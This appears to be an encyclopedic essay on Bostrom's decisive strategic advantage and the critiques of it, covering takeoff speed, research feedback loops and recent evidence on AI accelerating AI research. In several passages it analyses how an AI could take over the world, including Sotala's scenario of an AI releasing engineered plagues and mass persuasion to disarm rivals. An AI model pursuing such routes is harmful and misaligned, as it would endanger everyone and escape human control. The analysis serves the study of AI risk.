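# Slow-takeoff critiques of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and the replies to them

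## Bostrom's argument that one AI project could gain decisive power

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He argued that the first project to build such a machine might gain a DSA and then determine the future for everyone else. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have disputed the argument ever since, mostly over whether AI would improve fast enough, and in few enough hands, for one project to get that far ahead. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a 2015 review, Miles Brundage called the book by far the best work on its subject but thought that it "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid takeoff followed by a global takeover.

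### Bostrom's terms

Bostrom calls AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff. It begins when the best AI system matches one ordinary adult who has the usual books, computers and other aids. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity. The crossover is the point in between after which the system's own work, rather than its developers', drives most of its further improvement.

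Under Bostrom's definition, a project has a DSA when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Being the richest company or the strongest army is not enough. A project could have a DSA without using it, but if it used one to suppress its rivals, it could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom uses the term abstractly, so a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of effectively enforced global norms would all count. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several projects or AI systems hold comparable power.

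He sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do about it | Projects in takeoff at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days | Almost nothing they had not prepared beforehand | Almost certainly one |
| Moderate | Months to years | Respond with the institutions they already have | One or several |
| Slow | Decades to centuries | Negotiate treaties, train experts, try things and correct them | Very probably several |

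Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he didn't rule out a slow one. He conceded that the closest precedents, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took at least decades or centuries, and that the historical base rate for anything faster is zero.

### Why he expected speed

His reasoning rests on a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

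Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so when it is high, a lot of work produces a small gain. Bostrom admits that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. Its use is to separate the question of how much effort goes into improving the system from the question of how hard the system is to improve.

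Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might fall around the human level. One missing insight might hold a project back for years, and once someone found it, the system could jump from below human level to well above it. A machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. If the software runs on modest hardware, its owners can buy more hardware.

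Optimization power, meanwhile, should rise. A project that shows promise attracts money and researchers, and past the crossover the system itself supplies most of the effort, so each gain increases the effort behind the next one. In Bostrom's example, steady outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months. The system then reaches the crossover and begins to add its own effort in proportion to its ability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within about 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. He offers this as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on recalcitrance continuing to fall as the system improves. If recalcitrance were constant and the system did all the work on itself, growth would only be exponential.

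The chapter was contested from the start. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, reconstructed its argument in ten steps and did not think the argument held. The most controversial step, in her view, was from fast progress to the crossover, the point where a system drives most of its own improvement. To show how far off a crossover can be, she imagined Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of it, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is far from an explosion, and a company would have to supply nearly all of its own inputs before the feedback mattered much.

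A participant in the same discussion objected to the Library of Congress example, arguing that a machine that could read that fast would surely have read most of the internet before it reached human level. This looks right in hindsight, since developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text well before those models could do much skilled work. The objection removes one source of a sudden jump, but it doesn't address the part of the argument about AI doing AI research.

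### The argument in four premises

Bostrom spreads the case for a DSA over two chapters and does not number its steps. Set in order, they are roughly these:

1. AI passes from modest to overwhelming ability quickly.
2. One project goes through that passage largely alone, without the rest of the world keeping up.
3. The project's lead in capability grows well beyond the gap that the usual lag between rivals would produce.
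4. A lead of that size is enough to dominate the world.

The third premise does not require the leader to be unusually far ahead in time. To estimate a typical lead, Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the superpowers raced each other to acquire during the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about 49 months after the United States. The gap was one month for putting a person into space and 60 months for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. He concludes that a gap of a few months to a few years is typical. Such gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, and the last column of the table is based on this comparison.

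Six races between two states are a small sample, and the state that was behind often had help from spies and published work. Bostrom thought surveillance and globalization might shorten such lags further, but he doubted the lags would disappear, because a rival that has backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch even if it can see everything the leader does.

In Bostrom's argument, acceleration turns an ordinary lag into an extraordinary lead. He pictures two cyclists climbing a hill, one a little behind the other, and the gap that opens when the first goes over the top. In his example, a moderate takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence at month 12. The follower starts at month 6 and reaches the crossover only at month 15, so the leader wins by a wide margin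 even though the two takeoffs overlap.

The same thing happens if one adds a six-month lag to Bostrom's growth example, a calculation he does not do himself. Until the crossover, the leader is about 26 percent ahead in capability. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, a follower on the same curve has grown less than fourfold. This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and much of the later debate is about that assumption.

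Bostrom acknowledged that imitation makes it harder for the front-runner to pull ahead, but he gave two reasons why this effect might weaken. A follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries because it has no platform to run them on. And an AI system, unlike a company, has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff would probably leave several contenders, none of them ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. But in a later chapter on multipolar outcomes, he describes a second transition that could still give one power a decisive strategic advantage. Two superintelligent powers emerge only days apart, when research runs thousands or millions of times faster than human research, and one of them makes a further breakthrough that turns its lead of a few days into a decisive advantage. He adds that this effect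 disappears if ideas also leak between the powers at a correspondingly higher speed, which weakens the scenario considerably. What matters then is how steep the new transition is relative to everything else going on at the time.

### How decisive is "decisive"?

The fourth premise has had less attention than the other three, perhaps because it seems obvious that a vastly more intelligent agent would get its way. One partial historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom writes that the country may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to achieve one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear program. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for something like this. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946,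 which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin rejected it.

The American nuclear monopoly may never have been decisive in Bostrom's sense. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The second argument seems stronger. The four-year lead was long by the standard of Bostrom's own table, but it gave the United States only a small number of nuclear weapons, which fell short of giving it control of the world.

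Bostrom draws a different lesson, about whether those able to seize power would be willing to do it. Governments tend to avoid risking everything on a gamble, they observe norms, and conspirators who seize power must fear that a smaller group among them will seize it next. Conquest in 1945 would also have done almost unthinkable damage. He argues that few of these restraints need apply to a superintelligent AI, which could be a single agent with no internal factions and no inclination toward caution. A large enough technological lead would also reduce the damage.

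Today, second-strike capability is a harder obstacle than reluctance. Several states can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating attack of their own. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed how AI might affect this capability in an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They see three ways AI might help an attacker remove it: destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and weapons, or building missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation. They argue that an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, and that such certainty remains very hard to reach.

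Nuclear-armed submarines are hard to find because they are quiet, seawater blocks radar, and the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one is enough for an attacker to lose. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of twelve submarines, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all twelve would be 54 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying the whole fleet, it would need a better than 99.9 percent chance against each submarine, and it could not rehearse the attack on the real target. Assuming independence favors the defender, though, because a new detection method that worked on one submarine might well work on all of them.

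The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked how many of these constraints would still hold in a very fast takeoff. Winter-Levy answered that the laws of physics would, and that states absorb new technology slowly even when it arrives overnight, because they have to test it, rewrite doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps. He also granted that other states can become dangerously vulnerable for a time if AI progresses faster than they can adapt. His point about slow institutions applies to a government that owns a superintelligence, but much less to a superintelligence that acts on its own. Govind Pimpale (2026) is more worried than Winter-Levy even about governments, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has held since the late 1950s.

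The usual reply to the deterrence objection is that a DSA need not come through a first strike. Bostrom imagined a leader persuading other populations to disarm through an extremely effective propaganda campaign. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argued in 2016 that an AI might need only a modest edge in one crucial ability, provided attack in that field is easier than defence. His example is an AI that releases engineered plagues and rebuilds with drone factories it has bought legally. He takes seriously the requirement that the AI have some way to keep the electricity on afterwards. A report from the research organisation RAND describes a route without an attack, which it calls decisive economic advantage. A bloc with better AI deploys it widely, reinvests the proceeds and widens the gap until the others cannot catch up.

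Not all of these routes escape the objection. Economic dominance does not remove the other side's missiles. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington still cannot push Moscow far on matters Moscow considers vital. So long as that holds, RAND's advantage may be permanent and very large without being a DSA by Bostrom's definition. Plague and persuasion could work without giving anyone a clear moment or target for retaliation. The threat of retaliation may also deter a digital mind less than a government. Bostrom notes that losing nine-tenths of a population is a weak deterrent if the dead can return from backups. Deterrence is therefore a greater obstacle to a state that hopes to rule the world through its AI than to an AI with its own aims.

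### Where the critics aim

The best-known critics dispute the earlier premises. Robin Hanson, an economist, disputes premise 2 because he sees no plausible way for one small project to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes premise 1 because he expects somewhat weaker AI to transform the economy before overwhelmingly powerful AI exists. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, criticizes the scenario behind premise 1, in which a human-like AI appears abruptly in a world that earlier systems have barely changed. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo replies to such critics by granting a gradual takeoff but still defending premise 3. He later found a serious mistake in his argument.

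## Hanson on whether one project could out-innovate the rest of the world

Robin Hanson reviewed *Superintelligence* on his blog in 2014. He thought machines might one day be better than people at almost every mental task, but he doubted that one small project could build such machines alone. He rejected a scenario he called a local explosion, in which a project with a tiny share of the world's resources has a machine that usually loses to one person with ordinary tools, and within weeks that machine can take over the world. He accepted that smarter machines might speed up the whole economy and that some firms would gain more than others, but he could not believe growth would be that uneven.

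### Many modules, many innovators

Hanson's argument starts by defining intelligence as only being good at mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining many specialized parts, or modules, that evolution has refined, and software combines modules that programmers wrote. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but Hanson doesn't think this suggests a single underlying ability. If most tasks draw on many modules, someone with better modules will do better at most tasks, even when the quality of each module varies independently.

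On this view, intelligence can't be improved in just one place. A system needs thousands of good modules to do a wide range of tasks well, and it needs better versions of most of them to out-innovate everyone else. Hanson thought this was far more innovation than a project the size of the early nuclear weapons or rocket programs could produce. He also doubted that a clever overall design could substitute for it. In nine years as an AI researcher, ending in the 1990s, he never saw the choice of architecture make a huge difference among reasonable options. He thought most software gains follow hardware gains, because good ideas usually have to wait until computers are cheap enough to run them.

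Hanson's economic argument is that a team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others build on the work. The team could deny the work to rivals by keeping it secret, but it would then give up the revenue it needs to grow. Better software may make it easier to write still better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as the project's own team, the project gains little advantage over them. This point about outsiders is the most important step in Hanson's argument because it would hold even if AI improved explosively.

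Hanson illustrates how odd the scenario looks to him by imagining someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop, then waves it about in the town square and orders everyone to bow. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and thousands of people to run it.

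Hanson made an exception for brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains. A nearly working emulation has little use, so the first working one could bring a sudden gain. It would also move much existing intelligence into a machine at once, without anyone having to invent its modules.

Otherwise he expects many projects that compete, trade and borrow from one another, in an economy that speeds up as a whole. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes a recap of his position. In that recap, the world economy enters a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months or faster.

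Hanson also complained that Bostrom never really argues for an explosion. This is too harsh, since Bostrom gives several reasons to expect speed. But those reasons are mostly about how fast a system could improve, and he explains much less about why the rest of the world would not improve along with it. Hanson noticed that Bostrom's chart of a takeoff shows the ability of all humanity as a flat line. The line is flat because Bostrom defined it as the present level, but the chart still leaves out whatever outsiders achieve in the meantime.

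### Seventeen doublings

Suppose a local explosion begins in a project with 1/100,000 of world output, or roughly a billion dollars a year. The project would have to grow 100,000-fold relative to the rest of the world to match it, which is nearly 17 doublings. Hanson says the world economy doubles every 15 years.

| Time the project takes to match the world | One doubling every | Speed compared with the world economy |
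|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 1.7 days | About 3,000 times as fast |
| One year | 22 days | About 250 times as fast |
| Five years | 110 days | About 50 times as fast |

These numbers are only illustrative. Starting larger helps less than one might expect, since a project with a thousandth of world output still needs ten doublings to match the world's output. Output is also an imperfect measure of power. A project far ahead in weapons or persuasion might dominate the world with much less than half of world output, and a project that matched the world's output might still face nuclear-armed states.

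Hanson's "few weeks" is not quite fair to Bostrom, who also allowed for a takeoff of months or years. The last two rows of the table are closer to that case. The longer periods weaken Hanson's objection but don't remove it, because even over five years the project has to outgrow everyone else by a factor of 50. A longer takeoff makes that growth more plausible, but it also gives rivals more time to copy the project's methods, buy its products or hire away its staff.

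### Yudkowsky's replies

Hanson had already argued about this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then wrote on the same blog. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of "a fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed "AI go FOOM".

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to learn from Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would make it better at building tools. Hanson pointed out that the team built remarkable tools and other people then adopted them, without Engelbart taking over anything. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had not changed the team's brains, which did most of the designing. An AI that improves its own design improves what does the designing, so each gain could contribute much more to the next.

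Yudkowsky also thought that such gains would tend to stay inside the project. A company that invents a better machine can sell it to any factory, but an improvement to one AI's internal design may be useless to an AI built differently. Hanson replied that, if so, systems made of shared and interchangeable parts would have a large advantage over isolated ones, because they could draw on everyone's work.

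Their deepest disagreement was over whether a few general insights can matter more than many small ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky relied heavily on human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, and natural selection had too little time to add a vast number of separate improvements, yet humans can do enormously more. Hanson agrees that human brain modules are not very different from those of other primates, but thinks the important differences were those that let people pass innovations on to one another. He attributes the rest of the gap in ability to the innovations that accumulated as a result.

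The evolutionary evidence partly undermines both positions. If a modest change to the brain made culture possible, then a small number of changes can matter a great deal, which is a problem for a theory in which ability always comes from thousands of improvements. But the gains from culture built up very slowly and went to a whole species rather than a single tribe.

In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that the human cortex more or less runs one uniform learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is basically what makes people intelligent. A commenter replied that the cortex seems to do roughly the same type of thing as today's language models, so other parts of the brain may supply whatever those models lack. Hanson answers proposals of this kind by arguing that, to be much better at learning in general, a project would have to be better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.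 He doubts that much useful theory covers them all.

He still held this view in 2023, when he put the probability of a foom scenario at much less than one percent. He reasoned that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, rarely improve abilities across the board and rarely stay secret within one project for long, so a technology that does all three should be rarer still. This argument is strongest if the three features are unrelated, but the first two probably aren't, since a method for general self-improvement would almost inevitably produce a big jump. His foom scenario also requires the AI to become an independent agent and its goals to change radically without its owners noticing. A company or government could have a DSA without either of these happening, even with a perfectly obedient AI, so Hanson's figure is not his probability of a DSA.

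### Whether research can outrun diminishing returns

Hanson's objection would still stand if AI improved explosively everywhere at once, but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will improve explosively at all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that the hypothesis requires very fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. With a doubling every two years, a thousandfold gain would take two decades, whereas Bostrom's own growth example reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need unusually strong evidence, because growth that looks explosive often levels off. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

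He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, because the industry kept adding money and people. The economist Bryan Caplan argues more bluntly in Econlib's *My Superintelligence Skepticism* that self-reinforcing processes eventually flatten out, and that even people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't get any smarter. That last point is weak against Yudkowsky, because those people cannot redesign their own brains.

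The semiconductor example supports Thorstad's point about productivity, but it also shows that progress can stay fast for decades if research effort grows quickly enough. An explosion therefore depends on whether AI can increase research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, try to answer this for AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. They hold the amount of hardware fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better algorithms, training methods and other software.

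In their framework, the result depends on a number usually called *r*, which is how many times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labor. In the simplest model of this kind,

length of the next doubling = length of the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it, such as a limit on how good software can get. If *r* is exactly 1, the doublings take equal time and growth is exponential. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and growth slows despite the feedback loop. The falling productivity Thorstad describes is compatible with any of these values.

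Eth and Davidson estimate the returns by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given standard by a factor of 18. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. If so, the first systems that can fully automate AI research could lead to dramatically better ones within months.

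This is also evidence against Hanson's claim that software progress mostly depends on hardware progress, but it isn't conclusive. The number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, because researchers also had more and more computing power for experiments in those years, and some of the progress may be due to that. Eth and Davidson recognize that fixed hardware would limit how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new system can take months. They think more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could plausibly get around both obstacles. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the initial speed-up and the limits of software in more detail. It relies heavily on the same estimates as the first paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

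A software explosion would give Hanson part of the mechanism he asked for, because one company could multiply its automated researchers on its own computers without buying anything from the rest of the world. But a rival that automated its research a few months later would get the same feedback loop, so the argument supports a fast takeoff more than it supports a single winner.

### The evidence from late 2026

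Hanson expected software to improve module by module and perhaps to rival people after centuries. AI has not developed that way. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) tested one general model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on physics, factual knowledge, coding, 3D design and robotics, and it came first or second in several of these fields. A single company trained the model rather than assembling it from thousands of separately built parts. In 2008 Hanson defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, but the general learning systems that Yudkowsky favored have done far better.

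Part of Hanson's account still holds. Progress remains uneven across tasks, since the same model gained five points overall on its predecessor but none on the firm's index of coding agents. Language models also resemble his exception for emulations in one respect, because training on human writing moves a great deal of existing human knowledge into a machine at once. But unlike the emulations he describes, language models were useful even when they only half worked, and companies sold them at every stage.

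The strongest evidence for Hanson is how close the leading laboratories are. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's best public model a score of 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. By mid-November Google had a model at 60, and OpenAI had overtaken it with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Astra three points behind Fable, but level with it on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. Lee's earlier comparison on Epoch's index, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also had OpenAI and Anthropic within two points of each other, each ahead in a different field.

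The gaps are larger further down the ranking. Among open-weight models, which their developers let anyone download, the best in October was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leader. The gap had been 3 points on the previous version of the index, but that version used different tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had not yet released its weights, so the models people could download were at least as far behind. Public rankings also cannot show how far ahead a laboratory may be with unreleased models.

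AI is already speeding up AI research inside one laboratory. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and more computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

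From these results, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Even the most aggressive of their earlier forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

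Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much more. Because computing power also drives progress, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experiments matter equally for finding better software, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster when research is faster, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

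Cotra's calculation partly supports both sides. If doubling the pace takes ten times the labor, returns are diminishing, as Thorstad would expect. But they have not stopped the acceleration, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), takes the finding as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. The finding rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large speed-up, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

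None of this shows that one laboratory is pulling far ahead of the rest. If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while OpenAI had not, a clear gap would probably have opened between their public models, and none has. Either OpenAI has sped up too or Anthropic's lead is in models it has not released. Hanson's assumption that improvements spread through trade is more doubtful. The laboratories sell access to their models, as he expected, but customers do not learn how to build a model by buying its answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

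## Christiano and Garfinkel on whether powerful AI would arrive suddenly

Hanson doubted that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues instead that by the time anyone builds overwhelmingly powerful AI, everyone else will have AI that is nearly as good. The leader would then have to pull away from companies and governments that are also moving very fast.

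### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano argues that someone will probably build a slightly worse version of a technology before the best version, because the worse one is easier to build. He also claims that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military strength. If both claims are right, weaker AI will transform the world before the strongest AI arrives.

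Christiano argues that investors have a reason to fund weaker AI first. If a project could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker AI that could still transform it, and collected six months of enormous profits. He thinks most technologies fit this pattern and calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

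Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that he also expects output to double in eight years before it doubles in two.

| Time for world output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
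| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In a fast takeoff, growth skips the middle rows. The test is fairly lenient, though, because a smoothly accelerating economy passes as long as each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before. An economy that doubles in eight years, then four, two and one, passes easily.

The name "slow takeoff" is misleading, because Christiano's version would count as moderate by Bostrom's definitions. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano expects a gap of years between AI that produces 50 percent growth and AI that produces 100 percent growth, whereas Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Christiano still expects an intelligence explosion, but one that starts in a world already growing quickly. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest,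 which is continuous but very steep. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

Christiano allows that in a world moving that fast, a lead of 12 months might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. But he thinks such a lead would be about as hard to get as building aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else, because a single year would contain decades' worth of ordinary progress. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's third premise, because he took his typical lags of months to years from the Cold War, when technology moved at an ordinary pace. If lags shrink as progress speeds up, those figures overstate the leader's advantage.

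In 2021 Christiano still gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects. He had meant to set the test's threshold beyond any historical precedent. When someone pointed out two apparent precedents in estimates of output from around the time of the Agricultural Revolution, he accepted the correction but doubted the ancient figures.

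### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

Yudkowsky had argued against Hanson that in human evolution, a small step from chimpanzee-like brains brought an enormous gain in ability. Christiano thought this was the best argument for a fast takeoff. If AI develops similarly, systems might be of little use until the very last step.

Christiano answers that evolution favored whatever helped individual animals to reproduce, not usefulness, and an ability to do science would hardly have helped a chimpanzee. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make each system as useful as they can, so an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would be nothing like a chimpanzee. Christiano thought such an AI, introduced into the world of 2018, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

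Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* almost line by line in September 2021. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, he and Christiano met on a chat server on the 14th to try to identify where they disagreed. Yudkowsky granted that developers have different aims from evolution, but he took the human case as evidence about which designs are possible. He argued that a fairly small change to a brain suited to chimpanzee life produced one that could also build nuclear plants, and that developers' better intentions do not eliminate such steps.

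Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect, arguing that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. He could think of no earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with a tenth of Amazon's market value. This example is weaker than it looks because Christiano's prediction is about a whole industry, and Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries sometimes make money before their greatest achievement.

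His better example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, about 1/22,000 of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI has a similar threshold, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

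The reactor comparison leaves out human AI researchers. A reactor below the threshold still amplifies neutrons from an outside source by a factor of 1/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. The factor is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If AI amplifies human research in a similar way, people should see research speeding up well before AI can sustain progress alone. How much warning they get depends on how quickly *k* rises, which neither Christiano's argument nor Yudkowsky's establishes.

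Yudkowsky also rejected world output as the measure. He expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulation and institutional inertia would keep earlier systems from transforming the economy, however capable they were. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely changes how soon people get it, because approval and manufacturing take most of the time.

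Kokotajlo had made a related argument in 2020, in a post against using GDP as a metric for AI progress. He argued that the important event is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the transition to advanced AI ends. More capable AI would bring about both that point and faster growth, but possibly through different capabilities, and with different delays. An AI that only has to neutralize its opponents could succeed long before businesses reorganize around a new technology.

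Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before growth does. It is weak evidence for a single winner, though, because several rival states made the conquests over about two centuries. Kokotajlo reported that Christiano remained unconvinced, partly because Christiano expected companies to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier inventions.

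Christiano's main argument holds despite this, but his doubling test is less reliable. Rivals with nearly equal AI would limit a leader whether or not anyone had used that AI to grow the economy. Someone relying on the test could therefore wrongly predict a decisive strategic advantage or wrongly rule one out.

### Garfinkel's missing step

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a conference talk, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the classic scenario begins with a single system making a massive jump in ability over a short time, and he saw no clear reason to expect one. He developed this point in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), which separates two hypotheses that people often treat as one, though either could be true without the other. The first is sudden emergence, in which human-level AI appears abruptly after a long run of mostly unimportant systems. The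 second is an explosive aftermath, in which AI becomes vastly more capable soon after reaching that level.

Garfinkel objects that the classic texts argue at length for an intelligence explosion but largely assume that powerful AI would emerge suddenly. He did not remember anything in *Superintelligence* that directly compared a sudden arrival with a gradual one. This is slightly unfair to Bostrom, who described a sudden arrival in his missing-insight scenario, though he offered little evidence that AI would develop that way.

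Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours interviewed Garfinkel in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). Garfinkel called the sudden arrival of powerful AI the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, there are only narrow systems for years, such as programs that recognize images, and they barely change the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears with roughly the abilities of a human mind.

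The alternative he described in most detail is smooth expansion, in which AI can do more of the tasks that people do each year, and individual systems become more general and work independently for longer. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already does most things far better, and many other highly capable systems exist. He also took seriously Eric Drexler's view that specialized systems might continue to do most of the work. He thought the most likely outcome was some messy mixture that would be hard to describe.

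Lempel suggested that an explosion might start as soon as a narrow AI became good at research. Garfinkel answered that research consists of many different tasks. Making better computer chips, for example, involves designing them, building factories, obtaining materials and many other jobs. He expected AI to take over these jobs gradually, with no single year in which science went from manual to automated.

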